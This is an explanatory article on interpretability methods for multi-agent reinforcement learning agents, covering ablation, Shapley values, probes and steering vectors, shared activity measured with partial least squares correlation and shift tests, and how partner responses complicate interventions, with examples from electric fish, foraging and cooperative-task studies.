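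The number of combinations doubles with each added unit. The swarming controller's 40 units have about a trillion combinations, so researchers have to estimate Shapley values from a sample. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 random orders. Using that many orders would require about 40,000 different ablations for the swarming controller and 512,000 for the electric fish's GRU, each tested over several episodes. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) reports faster variants and applies them to evolved food-foraging networks with up to 100 elements.

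Later work applies the method to larger networks and more detailed outputs. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure how units contribute to outputs with thousands of parts, such as the pixels of an image. In a forager, a similar analysis could measure a unit's contribution to eating, biting and signalling separately. A single score could miss a unit that increases biting but doesn't affect how much the forager eats.

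Shapley values take a long time to compute, and much of each unit's value comes from badly damaged networks. When units are restored in random order, on average half of the other units are still ablated when a given unit returns. The hidden states of these damaged networks may be unlike any that the intact agent reaches. The values also depend on whether ablation sets units to zero or to their average. Shapley values can help find units that single ablations miss, but a researcher still has to work out what those units do.

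### Steering the electric fish

No comparable intervention on hidden units exists for the electric fish. Singh and colleagues said in the first version of their paper, from November 2025, that their framework makes ablation and steering possible, and they planned steering experiments. The revised version reports interventions only on the fish's senses, signals and surroundings, such as silencing one fish's pulses, changing the layout of the food, and replacing a fish with a scripted one. These experiments cannot show whether the policy uses the variables that probes decode from its hidden state.

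The existing probes would be a good starting point for such a test. A probe predicts the distance to the other fish as w · h + b. If the researchers add

α · w / (w · w)

to the hidden state, the predicted distance changes by exactly α. With α at −20 cm, the probe would place the other fish 20 cm closer than before. Singh and colleagues found that a fish's pulse rate varies with its distance from its nearest neighbour, which gives a specific prediction. If the network uses this distance code to set its pulse rate, the steered fish should pulse at about the rate it normally would with a neighbour 20 cm closer. An equally large push along the direction for wall distance should not have the same effect.

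The network may still use distance even if the test fails. The probe's weights give the best prediction of distance, but they may point in a different direction from the one in which the hidden state moves when a neighbour approaches. The researchers could therefore also try a second vector, the average hidden state with a neighbour near minus the average with a neighbour far away. They would have to choose between adding a vector once, whose effect the GRU may erase within a few steps, and adding it at every step, which prevents the network from correcting the false distance. Steering can fail even when decoding works well, as it did in another multi-agent task where researchers tried to steer an agent by changing its representation of its partner's goal.

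## Do agents represent what others are doing or intending?

The variable that decodes best from the electric fish is the distance to the other fish, which describes where a neighbour is. Studies of other multi-agent tasks have also tested whether a trained agent represents what another agent is about to do or where it is trying to go. Position, next action and destination are hard to separate because they are usually correlated. A forager heading for a patch is often already close to it, and its next movement usually brings it closer. A probe for the forager's destination can therefore score well on a hidden state that encodes only the forager's position.

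### Position, next action and goal

The three differ only in particular situations. Suppose a neighbour is in the middle of a narrow east-west passage, open at both ends. One food patch lies north of the passage and another south, and the neighbour can reach either patch from either end.

| Case | Position | Next step | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Middle | East | North patch |
| B | Middle | East | South patch |
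| C | Middle | West | North patch |
| D | Middle | West | South patch |

Suppose a second forager watches a neighbour in four cases. The neighbour starts from the same position each time, but it takes one next step in A and B and a different one in C and D. Each pair covers the same two destinations. If the watcher's hidden state contains only the neighbour's position, no probe can distinguish any of the cases. If it also contains the neighbour's next step, a probe can tell A from C, but not A from B, because those differ only in destination. Researchers could fit a destination probe to A and B, then test it on C and D, to find out whether the hidden state encodes the destination in the same way whichever step the neighbour takes.

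This test works only if the watching forager's current observation is the same in every case. Any difference in its hidden state must then come from earlier observations, which must have included a clue to the neighbour's destination. If that clue was the neighbour emptying the south patch, the hidden state may record only that the patch is empty, which is enough to predict where the neighbour will go. To check, researchers could show the forager the same empty patch with nobody in the passage. If the probe still outputs "north", it is probably detecting the state of the patch.

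Exact matches are rare in recorded episodes, so a more practical test measures how much the hidden state h adds, on average, to the current observation o:

added information = U(goal | o) − U(goal | o, h)

If a neighbour is equally likely to be heading for either of two destinations, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its goal. If its visible position already lets an observer predict the destination correctly 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The hidden state can add at most that much information about the goal, however well a probe scores.

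*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) applied a measure of this form to agents' own actions in 37 cooperative scenarios. Every policy's actions depended to some extent on its history, but only 43% of the policies needed memory to earn high rewards. So even if a hidden state adds information about a neighbour, the agent may do just as well without that information.

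A forager trained by reward has no label for its goal, so researchers usually substitute something they can record. For example, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tests how well an agent predicts its partner's next movement in the cooking game Overcooked. Other methods use a future state of the environment. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that any one such choice always captures intent. The place where a neighbour ends up is also an imperfect substitute, since the neighbour may have changed course after finding its first choice occupied. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning each agent a private goal or by scripting the neighbour.

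### Reading destinations from agents without memory

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018), an early attempt to decode intentions, used a task in which three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. The agents shared a reward that was higher when every landmark had an agent close to it and lower when agents collided. Each agent received its own position and velocity, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. Its network had two hidden layers of 128 units and no recurrence.

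Matiisen and colleagues recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps each. For every step, they fitted a linear classifier to predict which landmark each of the other agents would cover at the end of the episode. Classifiers using the first hidden layer were right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Those using the raw observations or the second hidden layer were less accurate.

The researchers first had to make sure that a classifier couldn't predict an agent's landmark from its habits alone. In the original training, each agent's data always appeared in the same place in the others' observations, and the agents developed favourite landmarks. In one run, an agent took the same landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the three agents spread out successfully, so a classifier could predict its landmark almost perfectly without any information about the current episode. To prevent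 this, the researchers used agents trained with the other agents' data in a new random order in each episode.

These networks have no memory, so their hidden layers depend only on the current observation. The result cannot show that an agent remembers evidence about a goal that is no longer visible. The extended journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), reports an accuracy of 55% to 80% and suggests that prediction works even at the first step because each agent may just go to the closest landmark. A linear classifier cannot calculate distances from coordinates, but a hidden layer can do part of that calculation. This would explain why the hidden layer gave better predictions than the observations.

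An agent's own plan could also account for some of the accuracy. When the three agents end up at three different landmarks, knowing one agent's destination leaves two options for each of the others, so a classifier that detected only the agent's own destination would be right half the time. The proper baseline for predicting a partner's goal is therefore a classifier given the agent's own goal and the visible positions, rather than one that guesses at random.

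The agents may not need the variable that the classifier predicts. Matiisen and colleagues note in the journal version that an agent only has to work out whether its own intended landmark will be free, not where each of the others will go. Agents trained in a fixed order could not reliably do even that. Matiisen and colleagues paired them with two simple agents that each went straight to a fixed landmark, leaving one free. The agent with the 99% preference succeeded in 78% of episodes when its favourite landmark was free, but in only 5% and 2% when the free landmark was one of the other two. Agents trained in random order did about equally well with both kinds of partner.

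Coordination can arise from distances alone, even when it seems to depend on reading a partner's plan. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024), predators without memory chased a faster prey. When two predators shared the reward for a catch, one chased while the other often took a different route and blocked the prey's escape. The map of where the chaser spent its time had a correlation of 0.65 with the prey's map, compared with 0.01 for the blocker's. When only the predator that made the catch was rewarded, both chased, and their maps had correlations of 0.83 and 0.78 with the prey's.

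Tsutsui and colleagues examined the networks using t-SNE, a method that arranges patterns of activity on a flat map so that similar patterns lie close together. In the predators that shared rewards, the map was clearly organised by each predator's distance to the prey. The other predator's distance to the prey was not an input, although the network could calculate it from the relative positions it received. A map like this is weaker evidence than a held-out probe score because it depends on visual judgement. However, the researchers also hand-coded predators that chose their moves according to these distances, and these behaved much like the trained ones. A predator can therefore act as a blocker without representing what the chaser intends.

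### Keeping track of two positions

An agent needs memory to follow a neighbour it cannot currently see. *Not so griddy* (Redman, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) shows that a recurrent network can learn to track two agents by adding up their movements. The network received the starting positions, then only the speed and direction of each agent at every step. Redman and colleagues used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, to train it to produce a pattern of activity that marked both agents' locations at each step.

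The network's position estimates had an error below 10 cm on nearly half of the 5,000 test paths. Networks trained to track one agent had errors of about a metre when they had to track two, so tracking two agents required a different solution. Some units in the two-agent networks responded to the position of one agent relative to the other, often most strongly when the two were close together. Removing the units with the most information about relative position increased the error more than removing an equal number of random units, and more than removing units that responded to borders or to regular grids of locations.

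This is good evidence that the network uses relative position to do its task. It is much weaker evidence about foragers, because the network never chooses an action and always receives the other agent's exact movement. A fish has to infer its neighbour's movement from intermittent pulses, and it may gain no reward from tracking that neighbour.

### Waiting for a partner

The most detailed study of partner-related units in agents trained by reward is *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). It uses similar tasks for mice and artificial agents. Two mice sat on either side of a transparent, perforated divider. Each had a port to poke with its nose and another that dispensed water. Both received water only if they poked within a set time of each other, which the researchers shortened from 3 seconds to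 0.75 seconds during training. By the end, 76% of pairs coordinated better than chance. Pairs coordinated less well when an opaque divider blocked their view.

Jiang and colleagues recorded 12,798 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in social decisions. Some responded to the partner's position relative to its port. With the opaque divider in place, the share of these neurons fell by 76%, while the share responding to the mouse's own position fell by 23%. The partner signal therefore depended mainly on what the mouse could currently sense. Silencing the region for one second before a poke made coordination less successful, but silencing it afterwards did not affect the next trials.

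The artificial agents moved on an 8-by-8 grid, split down the middle by a barrier. Entering the port's square counted as a poke, and the two agents had to poke within two steps of each other. They earned 4 points for each success, including the drink that followed, and lost 0.5 for each failed poke and 0.1 for each step. The ports moved after every success, so the agents couldn't repeat a fixed route. Each agent had its own ungated recurrent network of 256 units, trained with PPO. Jiang and colleagues trained ten pairs, first to poke and drink independently, then to cooperate.

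Cooperating agents learned to wait. If one was close to its port while its partner was still far away, it often stood still or moved back. To find the units involved, the researchers correlated each unit's activity with the agents' distances from their ports. They then shifted the activity in time by random amounts, 500 times, to find out how large a correlation would arise by chance. They identified three overlapping kinds of unit:

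- **Partner units** followed the partner's distance from its port.
- **Hold units** followed the difference between the two distances, and were active when the agent was close and its partner was far away.
- **Proceed units** followed both distances, and were active when both agents were approaching their ports.

All three kinds were more common after cooperative training than before. Jiang and colleagues then zeroed up to 40 hold or proceed units in each network, starting with the most strongly correlated.

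| Units removed | Total pokes | Successful trials | Failed pokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Down 73% | Fewer | No increase |
| Hold | Little change | Fewer | More |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The random units came from those without a significant correlation. Removing enough of them to account for as much of the network's variance as the hold or proceed units still had little effect. This is level 3 evidence, since the selected units affect behaviour and the amount of activity removed does not fully explain the damage.

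The result for hold units is more informative than the result for proceed units. Without hold units, the agents poked about as often but at the wrong times, as we would expect if these units help an agent to wait. Removing proceed units may have reduced pokes simply because these units also track the agent's own distance from its port, and losing them could make the port harder to reach, with or without a partner. Removing them while the agent performs the solo task would test this. Because the agents made 73% fewer pokes, they had far fewer opportunities to fail, so the lack of an increase in failed pokes is hard to interpret by itself.

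None of these units shows that an agent represents a hidden intention. The input contains both agents' coordinates and the locations of both ports at every step, so the network can calculate all the distances without memory. The partner's goal is also almost certain, because the partner always has to reach its port before a poke. Removing the partner's location from the input reduced the number of successful trials, which confirms that the agents use it. The researchers could test whether the agents also remember it by hiding the partner for a few steps and checking whether the partner units still track its movement.

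### Learning how well a partner works

Some facts about a partner do take time to observe. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025), a GRU agent made soup in Overcooked with partners that differed in how fast they did each job. One partner might prepare ingredients quickly but serve slowly, and another the reverse. The agent could choose which job its partner did at each step. A single observation did not show the partner's speed, so the agent had to learn it by watching the partner over time.

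Probes recovered the partner's speed at both jobs from the agent's hidden state. Their accuracy was no better than chance at the start of an episode and improved as it went on. Accuracy was highest for agents trained with many partners, lower for agents trained with only one, and lowest for agents that had trained with many partners but couldn't choose their jobs. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents learn to represent a partner's abilities when they can use the information.

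Halfway through some episodes, the researchers replaced the agent's partner, which was faster at the first job, with one that was faster at the second. The agent switched to giving its partner mostly the second job, and soup production recovered. The agent must therefore use some information about how its partner is doing, but that information could be quite crude, such as a signal that the partner has done nothing for several steps.

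Two features of the probes weaken the internal evidence. The first is that each probe received the average of all hidden states up to a given moment. If a unit switches on briefly whenever the partner acts, its average over 100 steps reveals how often the partner acts, even though the network never stores that figure. A probe fitted to a single hidden state would avoid this problem. The averaging would also help to explain why speed was decodable even in agents that had trained with only one partner, and so had little need to represent differences in speed.

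The other possibility is that the hidden state records the agent's own decisions. If an agent tends to assign its partner whichever job the partner does faster, its hidden state will record that assignment, and a probe can use it to predict the partner's speed. Agents that couldn't assign jobs had no such decision to record, which may explain some of their lower scores. Researchers could check this by comparing moments when the agent had given the same instruction to partners of different speeds.

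Mon-Williams and colleagues did not alter the hidden state, but they suggest starting an agent with the final hidden state from an earlier episode and testing whether it adapts faster to the same partner. Using the hidden state from an episode with the opposite kind of partner would be a better test, because the agent should start by assigning the wrong job.

### A partner with a private destination

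*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (Calvin Cao, 2026), a small experiment on a personal blog, comes closest to testing whether agents represent a partner's hidden goal. Two agents start in a shared area at the bottom of a 9 by 7 grid, where three corridors lead to three goals at the top. Each agent receives its own goal but not its partner's, and both lose reward if they collide.

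Cao used a version of the recurrent network from the Sokoban studies, whose hidden state keeps the layout of the board, and a linear probe to predict the partner's corridor from one agent's hidden state. The probe's macro F1, which combines precision and recall and is averaged over the three corridors, rose from 0.344 at the start, about what guessing would give, to 0.903 by step five.

This rise shows that information about the partner's corridor enters the hidden state during the episode, but not that the agent infers a goal it cannot see. The board is only seven squares high, so after five steps the partner may already be in its corridor or directly below it. A probe would then also score highly on a network that represented only the partner's position. Cao does not report a probe on the observations for comparison. A stricter test would use only moments when the partner is on the same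 square of the shared area but has different goals.

Cao next tried to change what the agent represents. He took the probe's direction for one corridor, scaled it to match the size of the hidden state, and added it to that state while the agent was running. The probabilities of the agent's next action shifted slightly, but its longer-term behaviour did not change. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a stronger immediate effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large. In Sokoban, by contrast, adding probe directions often made the player take a different route.

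He thinks the most likely explanation is that the policy does not read the partner's goal along the direction the probe found. At least two other explanations are possible. The partner stays visible, so the next observation may correct the false information. Or the agent may have little use for its partner's goal, since it already has its own destination and can avoid collisions by reacting to the partner's position.

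Cao also worries that the result could be an artefact of the two agents sharing parameters. Shared weights cannot pass the partner's private goal to the agent during a test, but they mean that the agent has only learned to interpret a partner that behaves exactly as it would. Pairing the agent with one from a different training run would show how much the probe's success depends on this similarity.

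In a follow-up, Cao added a probe direction for the concept "dish" to an existing Overcooked agent with a GRU. The team's score fell by 20 points, but he could not tell what the change had made the agent represent. He reports no comparison with a random vector.

### How a probe can miss the direction that matters

Cao's geometric explanation is easiest to follow with a hidden state of only two numbers, x and y. Let g be the partner's goal, with +1 for the right corridor and −1 for the left. Both numbers contain a copy of g with some random noise, but y is noisier:

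x = g + noise with variance 0.1

y = g + noise with variance 0.9

The best linear probe relies mostly on the cleaner copy. Its weights are inversely proportional to the noise, so it predicts the goal from

p = 0.9x + 0.1y

and answers "right" when p is positive. Suppose the policy uses only y, and gives way on the right whenever y is positive. Training could produce such a policy if y happened to be better connected to the action, since a reward-based algorithm stops improving the policy once it works well enough.

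Now take a typical hidden state for a partner going right, (1, 1), and try to make the agent treat its partner as going left. The smallest push that moves p from 1 to −1 is along the probe's own direction, and it changes the hidden state by about (−2.20, −0.24):

| | x | y | Probe | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | Right | Gives way on the right |
| After the probe's push | −1.20 | 0.76 | Left | Gives way on the right |
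| After a push of (−2, −2) | −1 | −1 | Left | Gives way on the left |

Pushing along the probe's direction completely reverses the probe's prediction but barely changes y, so the agent behaves as before. The policy uses the partner's goal here, and the probe predicts that goal accurately. The intervention fails only because the direction that best predicts the goal differs from the one that affects the action.

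The push in the last row is a difference between two average hidden states, like the second steering vector for the electric fish. It changes both copies together, as a real change of goal would. If this push also had no effect when the partner's goal should matter, that would be better evidence that the policy does not use that goal. In the corridor task, both averages should come from moments when the partner is on the same square, because otherwise the push would also change where the partner appears to be.

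## What does correlated activity between two agents show?

A probe compares an agent's hidden state with a fact about its partner that the researcher chose in advance. Researchers can also compare two agents' hidden states directly and look for activity that rises and falls together. Such correlations are easy to find, but two networks can produce them without influencing each other.

### Partial least squares correlation

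With 512 units in each fish, comparing every unit of one with every unit of the other would give about 262,000 correlations. Partial least squares correlation (PLSC) instead looks for a weighted sum of one agent's units that varies along with a weighted sum of the other's. Singh and colleagues applied it to their electric fish in these steps:

1. Record both agents' hidden states at the same time steps. Put the first agent's in a matrix X, with one row per step and one column per unit, and the second agent's in a matrix Y.
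2. Subtract each column's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that no unit dominates because of its scale.
3. Calculate the cross-covariance matrix, C = XᵀY. An entry is far from zero if one unit of the first agent and one unit of the second vary together.
4. Split C by singular value decomposition, C = UΣVᵀ. The first column of U contains a weight for each unit of the first agent, and the first column of V does the same for the second. Of all weights with the same overall length, these give the two sums with the largest covariance. The first entry of Σ, the first singular value, measures how large it is. The remaining columns give further pairs of directions, each at right angles to the earlier ones.
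5. Calculate the weighted sums, a = Xu and b = Yv, where u and v are the first columns of U and V, and correlate a with b. Repeat for the other pairs of columns.

Here is a made-up example with two units per agent and four time steps. The columns already average zero, and we can skip the scaling.

| Step | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
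| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Multiplying the columns gives this cross-covariance matrix:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 4 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 |

The first pair of directions has weights (1, 0) for agent A and (0.71, 0.71) for agent B. The weighted sums are 1, 1, −1, −1 for A and 1.41, 1.41, −1.41, −1.41 for B. Their correlation is 1, although A1 has a correlation of only 0.71 with either of B's units alone. The second singular value is zero, so the remaining activity (A2 in agent A and the difference between B1 and B2 in agent B) is unique to each agent.

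If we move agent B's rows down by one step and put the last row at the top, the two records no longer match in time. PLSC still finds a correlation of 1, now with weights of 0.71 and −0.71 for B. It searches for weights that make the two records agree, and four steps are too few to constrain that search. Real recordings are much longer, but they also have hundreds of units per agent, each with its own weight. A high PLSC correlation therefore means little until we know how high a correlation PLSC finds between unrelated records.

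### Shared activity in mice and artificial agents

*Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (*Nature*, 2025), by Xingjian Zhang, Nguyen Phi and colleagues at UCLA, compares mice with artificial agents. The same laboratory produced the cooperation study with agents that learned to wait for a partner. According to UCLA Health's summary, *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, the team recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of interacting mice. They divided each animal's activity into a shared part, which varied with the partner's activity, and a unique part. The shared part was significantly larger in inhibitory neurons than in excitatory ones.

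The UCLA team then trained artificial agents on social and non-social tasks and analysed them in the same way. Shared activity emerged as the agents learned to interact. When the researchers disrupted this shared activity, the agents' social behaviour dropped substantially.

*mouse-run-run*, a public reproduction by the developer JacobLinCool, pairs a "chaser" with an "explorer". Each has its own ungated recurrent network of 256 units, and the two share no weights. JacobLinCool trained ten pairs on the social task and ten on the non-social one, using PPO for 80 million steps per pair. Chasers from the social task collided with a randomly acting opponent 8.98 times per episode, compared with 3.45 for chasers from the non-social task. The first PLSC correlation between socially trained partners was 0.74. This correlation is hard to judge because the summary of results doesn't include the corresponding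 value for non-social pairs or for time-shifted records.

The disruption experiment is good evidence that the agents use information in the shared directions (a level 3 claim), but not that the match between the two networks has an effect of its own. UCLA Health makes a stronger claim, presenting the disruption as direct evidence that synchronised activity causes social interaction. Suppose a chaser needs the distance to the explorer, and the explorer's network also tracks that distance. Both hidden states then contain the same number, so PLSC assigns it to the shared part. Erasing it from the chaser would stop the chase even if the explorer's network did not contain it, because the chaser would no longer have the distance.

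The reproduction supports the same conclusion. Its chasers still caught an opponent that acted at random and so had no learned activity to synchronise with. A direct test would erase the same directions in a chaser pursuing a scripted target. If the chase suffers just as much, the chaser was not relying on synchrony.

According to the UCLA summary, the shared activity comes from each partner representing the other's actions, not simply from both doing the same thing. This is plausible and needs no special mechanism. When the explorer turns, its own network has just produced the turn and the chaser's network detects it through sensory input, so the turn appears in both hidden states.

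### Correlation and distance in the electric fish

Singh and colleagues grouped pairs of fish by distance. The first PLSC correlation was highest when the fish were within 10 cm of each other, lower between 10 and 100 cm, and lowest beyond 100 cm. The number of statistically significant shared dimensions was about the same in the two nearer groups and dropped to near zero beyond 100 cm.

The limit of 100 cm is also the range of the Knollenorgans, beyond which one fish cannot sense the other. The drop beyond this distance rules out some explanations. All the fish have identical weights, and both members of a pair are in the same tank at the same point in the episode, however far apart they are. If any of these conditions were enough to produce significant shared dimensions, distant pairs should have them too.

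Several other things change at or below 100 cm, however:

- **Distance.** The distance from fish A to fish B equals the distance from B to A, and it is among the variables that decode best from the hidden state. Two networks that each track it will be correlated.
- **Size.** Within range, both networks receive both fish's sizes. These differ between episodes, so if the analysis joins data from several episodes, they will vary together in both networks.
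- **Pulses.** Each pulse enters the network of the fish that emitted it, as its last action, as well as the network of the fish that detected it.
- **Food.** Fish a few centimetres apart are often in the same patch, sensing and eating the same pellets.

The distance between fish A and fish B could produce a strong correlation on its own. If distance accounts for the same share of the variance along one direction in each fish, and the rest of the variance is unrelated, the correlation between those directions equals that share. For example, a share of 80% gives a correlation of 0.8. The correlation would vanish beyond 100 cm because neither fish can sense the distance there.

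These explanations require the fish to sense each other. Each network therefore has to register its surroundings, as the probes had already shown it does, but the two networks do not have to form a joint state or adjust to each other over time.

### Common input without any contact

Matching responses are especially likely in the fish because their networks have identical weights, so the same input causes the same change in both hidden states. The chaser and explorer have separate weights, which makes matching responses less likely but doesn't rule them out. PLSC weights each agent's units separately, so it can match two networks that store the same information in different units.

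Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, demonstrate this with twelve small networks in three groups of four. They trained each network separately to copy a fixed rule that differed between groups, and the networks exchanged no messages. When all twelve received the same inputs, a measure of how much information one network's hidden layer contains about another's clearly separated the three groups. When each network received its own random inputs, the measure no longer separated them, and its average value was almost the same within groups as between them.

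The second outcome was inevitable, because networks with independent inputs and no other connection must have independent hidden layers. The first is a warning that common input and similar training are enough to make agents look coordinated. Researchers cannot use the independent-input control with foragers, because a forager's senses are its only link to other agents, and making the inputs independent would also remove the interaction.

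Neuroscientists have had the same problem in studies of people. In *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*, Burgess (2013) paired brain recordings from people who had taken part separately and so could not have interacted. He still found apparent links, because the same experimental conditions had produced similar brain rhythms. More than a decade later, the systematic review *Environmental effects on inter-brain coupling* lists treating synchrony as proof of social communication among the field's recurring mistakes.

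### What a time shift controls for

Singh and colleagues tested significance by shifting one fish's record in time and moving the steps that ran past the end to the beginning. They compared the original result with the results from 30 such circular shifts.

The records are shifted because slow activity produces large correlations by chance. Suppose two fish never meet, and each one's activity changes so slowly that 1,000 steps contain only about ten independent values. The chance correlation between them will typically be about 1/√10, or 0.32. If all 1,000 values were independent, it would be about 0.03. As *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) explains, a circular shift keeps the slow pattern within each record and breaks only the alignment between the two, so the shifted pairs show how large the chance correlations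 are.

A common cause can easily produce a correlation that passes this test. Suppose two foragers cannot sense each other but happen to swim side by side through a series of patches. Each has one hidden unit, which is 1 inside a patch and 0 outside. The two units match at every step, so their correlation is 1. Shifting one record by a few hundred steps means its patch visits no longer coincide with the other's, so the correlation drops to around zero. The drop shows that the original records were aligned in time, but they were aligned because both foragers were passing through the same patches.

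The test also assumes that each record is stationary, meaning that its statistics stay the same over time. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) proved that a version of the test avoids excess false positives for stationary series. A foraging episode often isn't stationary, because the food runs out. As the food runs out, both fish may drift from one kind of activity to another, and a shift pairs the early steps of one fish with the late steps of the other. Shared drift can then look like a link between the fish. The lack of shared dimensions in distant pairs suggests that this was not a major problem here.

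Thirty shifts are also too few for the threshold that Singh and colleagues chose. A component counted as significant if its singular value and its correlation both exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the shifted results. With 30 values, that percentile lies between the highest and the second highest, so it depends on just two of the shifts. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) gives the usual formula for the p-value of a shift test, which counts the unshifted record as one of the possible alignments:

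p = (1 + number of shifts with a result at least as strong) / (1 + number of shifts)

The smallest possible value with 30 shifts is 1/31, or 3.2%. Reaching the intended 2.5% takes at least 39 shifts. An unrelated pair would exceed the threshold for either measure between 3.2% and 6.5% of the time, although requiring both to pass lowers the rate somewhat.

This matters little for the large contrast between nearby and distant pairs, but more for the exact number of shared dimensions. Singh and colleagues counted components in order and stopped at the first that failed, so one borderline component could end the count early. Using a few hundred shifts, each large enough to stay clear of the original alignment, would give a more stable count.

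### Separating interaction from common input

Zhang, Rose and Yartsev (2022), in *A unifying mechanism governing inter-brain neural relationship during social interactions*, recorded the same pairs of fruit bats together in one chamber and apart in two identical chambers. When apart, the bats were alone, heard the same recorded calls, or interacted with other partners. Frontal cortex activity was highly correlated between the two bats when they were together and almost uncorrelated when they were apart.

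Two bats in one chamber have more in common than the same calls, so the researchers also discarded every period in which both bats were doing the same thing. The correlation fell but remained clearly positive. They then used regression to remove the effect of each bat's own behaviour from its neural activity. The remaining activity still carried information about the other bat's behaviour.

Their model of these results suggests a test that could separate mutual influence from common input. The activity of each bat, a₁ and a₂, decays at a rate c and is pushed by the other bat's activity with strength k:

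da₁/dt = −c · a₁ + k · a₂ + b₁

da₂/dt = −c · a₂ + k · a₁ + b₂

Here, b₁ and b₂ stand for everything else that drives each bat. Adding the equations shows that the average of the two activities decays at the rate c − k, and subtracting them shows that the difference decays at c + k. With c = 1 and k = 0.5, the rates are 0.5 and 1.5. Mutual influence therefore makes the average decay more slowly and the difference decay faster. Common input adds the same amount to b₁ and b₂, so it affects the average but cancels out of the difference. If the difference between two agents' activities fluctuates faster when they can sense each other than when they cannot, that suggests mutual influence. Identical weights would help with this test in the fish, because each unit would have the same role in both networks and subtracting their hidden states would make sense. But a GRU is not linear, and two fish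 rarely receive exactly the same input, so the result would be only suggestive.

The fish simulation also allows a more direct check, because it records every likely common cause. Researchers could predict each fish's hidden state from the distance between the fish, both sizes, the nearby food and the time since the start, then run PLSC on the residuals. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) describes a shift test that accounts for such control variables. In one application, it gave a p-value of 0.0175, about three times the value from shifting the uncorrected record. However, the distance between two fish depends partly on how they respond to each other, so controlling for it may also remove some real interaction.

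### A partner that cannot respond

An earlier study, *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics* (Candadai, Setzler and colleagues, 2019), simulated pairs of robots in an empty arena. Each robot emitted a sound and heard the other's through two sensors. Two interconnected neurons controlled each robot's movements and the volume of its sound. To isolate the effect of live interaction, the study replaced one partner with a recording.

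The researchers used an evolutionary search to maximise the entropy of these neurons' activity. Entropy is high when the activity spreads evenly over many values. They did not reward any particular behaviour, but the pairs of robots evolved to move towards and away from each other in complex patterns. Two such neurons on their own can only settle to a fixed state or a repeating loop. During interaction, their activity never settled into a repeating pattern, because each robot's two neurons were part of a larger system that included the other robot.

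Candadai and colleagues then made one robot a "ghost" that replayed its movements from an earlier trial, whatever the live robot did. In the pair they describe in detail, the robots had entropies of 0.76 and 0.88 when both were live, but the live robot's entropy was 0.47 when its partner was a ghost. Entropy also fell in most other live robots paired with ghosts. They conclude that the complexity came from the robots responding to each other, not just from having a complicated partner.

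The ghost repeats its old movements, but the live robot may hear different sounds than before, because their volume depends on the distance between the two. Since the ghost cannot follow its partner or wait for it, they may drift apart. The live robot would then receive a weaker and simpler signal, which could also reduce its entropy. Comparing trials in which the live robot heard equally varied sounds would separate this effect from the effect of losing mutual response.

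The study measured the activity of one robot at a time, not the correlation between two, but the same design would work for PLSC. The partner could be a recorded fish, because the simulator can store its hidden state along with its movements and pulses. The scripted partner that Singh and colleagues used in some behavioural tests would not work because it has no hidden state. If a live fish's activity correlates with the recorded fish's as strongly as with a live partner's at the same distances, one fish sensing the other is enough to explain the correlation. A weaker correlation with the recording would be evidence that mutual response contributes.

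## Why is an intervention harder to interpret in a group?

When an experimenter alters one agent in a group, the other agents respond, and their responses become part of the result. A recorded partner can help explain that result.

Suppose an experimenter silences electric fish A. A nearby fish, B, no longer detects A's pulses, so it may turn another way or pulse at a different rate, which changes what A senses next. Clamping a hidden unit in A starts the same feedback once the clamp changes how A moves. Chaturvedi and colleagues avoided this by giving their clamped forager a stationary neighbour.

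### Direct and partner-mediated effects

In a simulation, three runs from the same starting point can separate the two parts of the effect:

1. Run the group normally and record every agent's actions.
2. Alter agent A and let its partners respond.
3. Alter agent A in the same way, but make its partners repeat their actions from the first run.

The difference between runs 1 and 2 is the total effect. The difference between runs 1 and 3 is the direct effect, which remains when the partners can't respond. The rest of the total effect passes through the partners' responses.

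In a made-up example, forager A normally eats 10 pellets, and clamping its hidden state slows it down. It then eats 8 pellets when its partners' recorded actions are replayed, but only 4 when its partners are live, because a live neighbour moves into its patch. The total effect of the clamp is −6 pellets, of which −2 is direct and −4 is partner-mediated.

A fourth run complicates this. In it, A behaves normally while its partners repeat their actions from run 2. The neighbour still moves into the patch, but A is now fast enough to reach most of the pellets first and eats 9.

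| | Partners act as in the normal run | Partners act as in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| A normal | 10 | 9 |
| A slowed | 8 | 4 |

A loses 2 pellets from the clamp alone and 1 from the neighbour's visit alone, but 6 when both occur. The neighbour's visit therefore accounts for a loss of 4 pellets when A forages slowly and 1 when it forages fast. A single percentage for "the part due to partners" would hide this difference, so it is better to report all four numbers.

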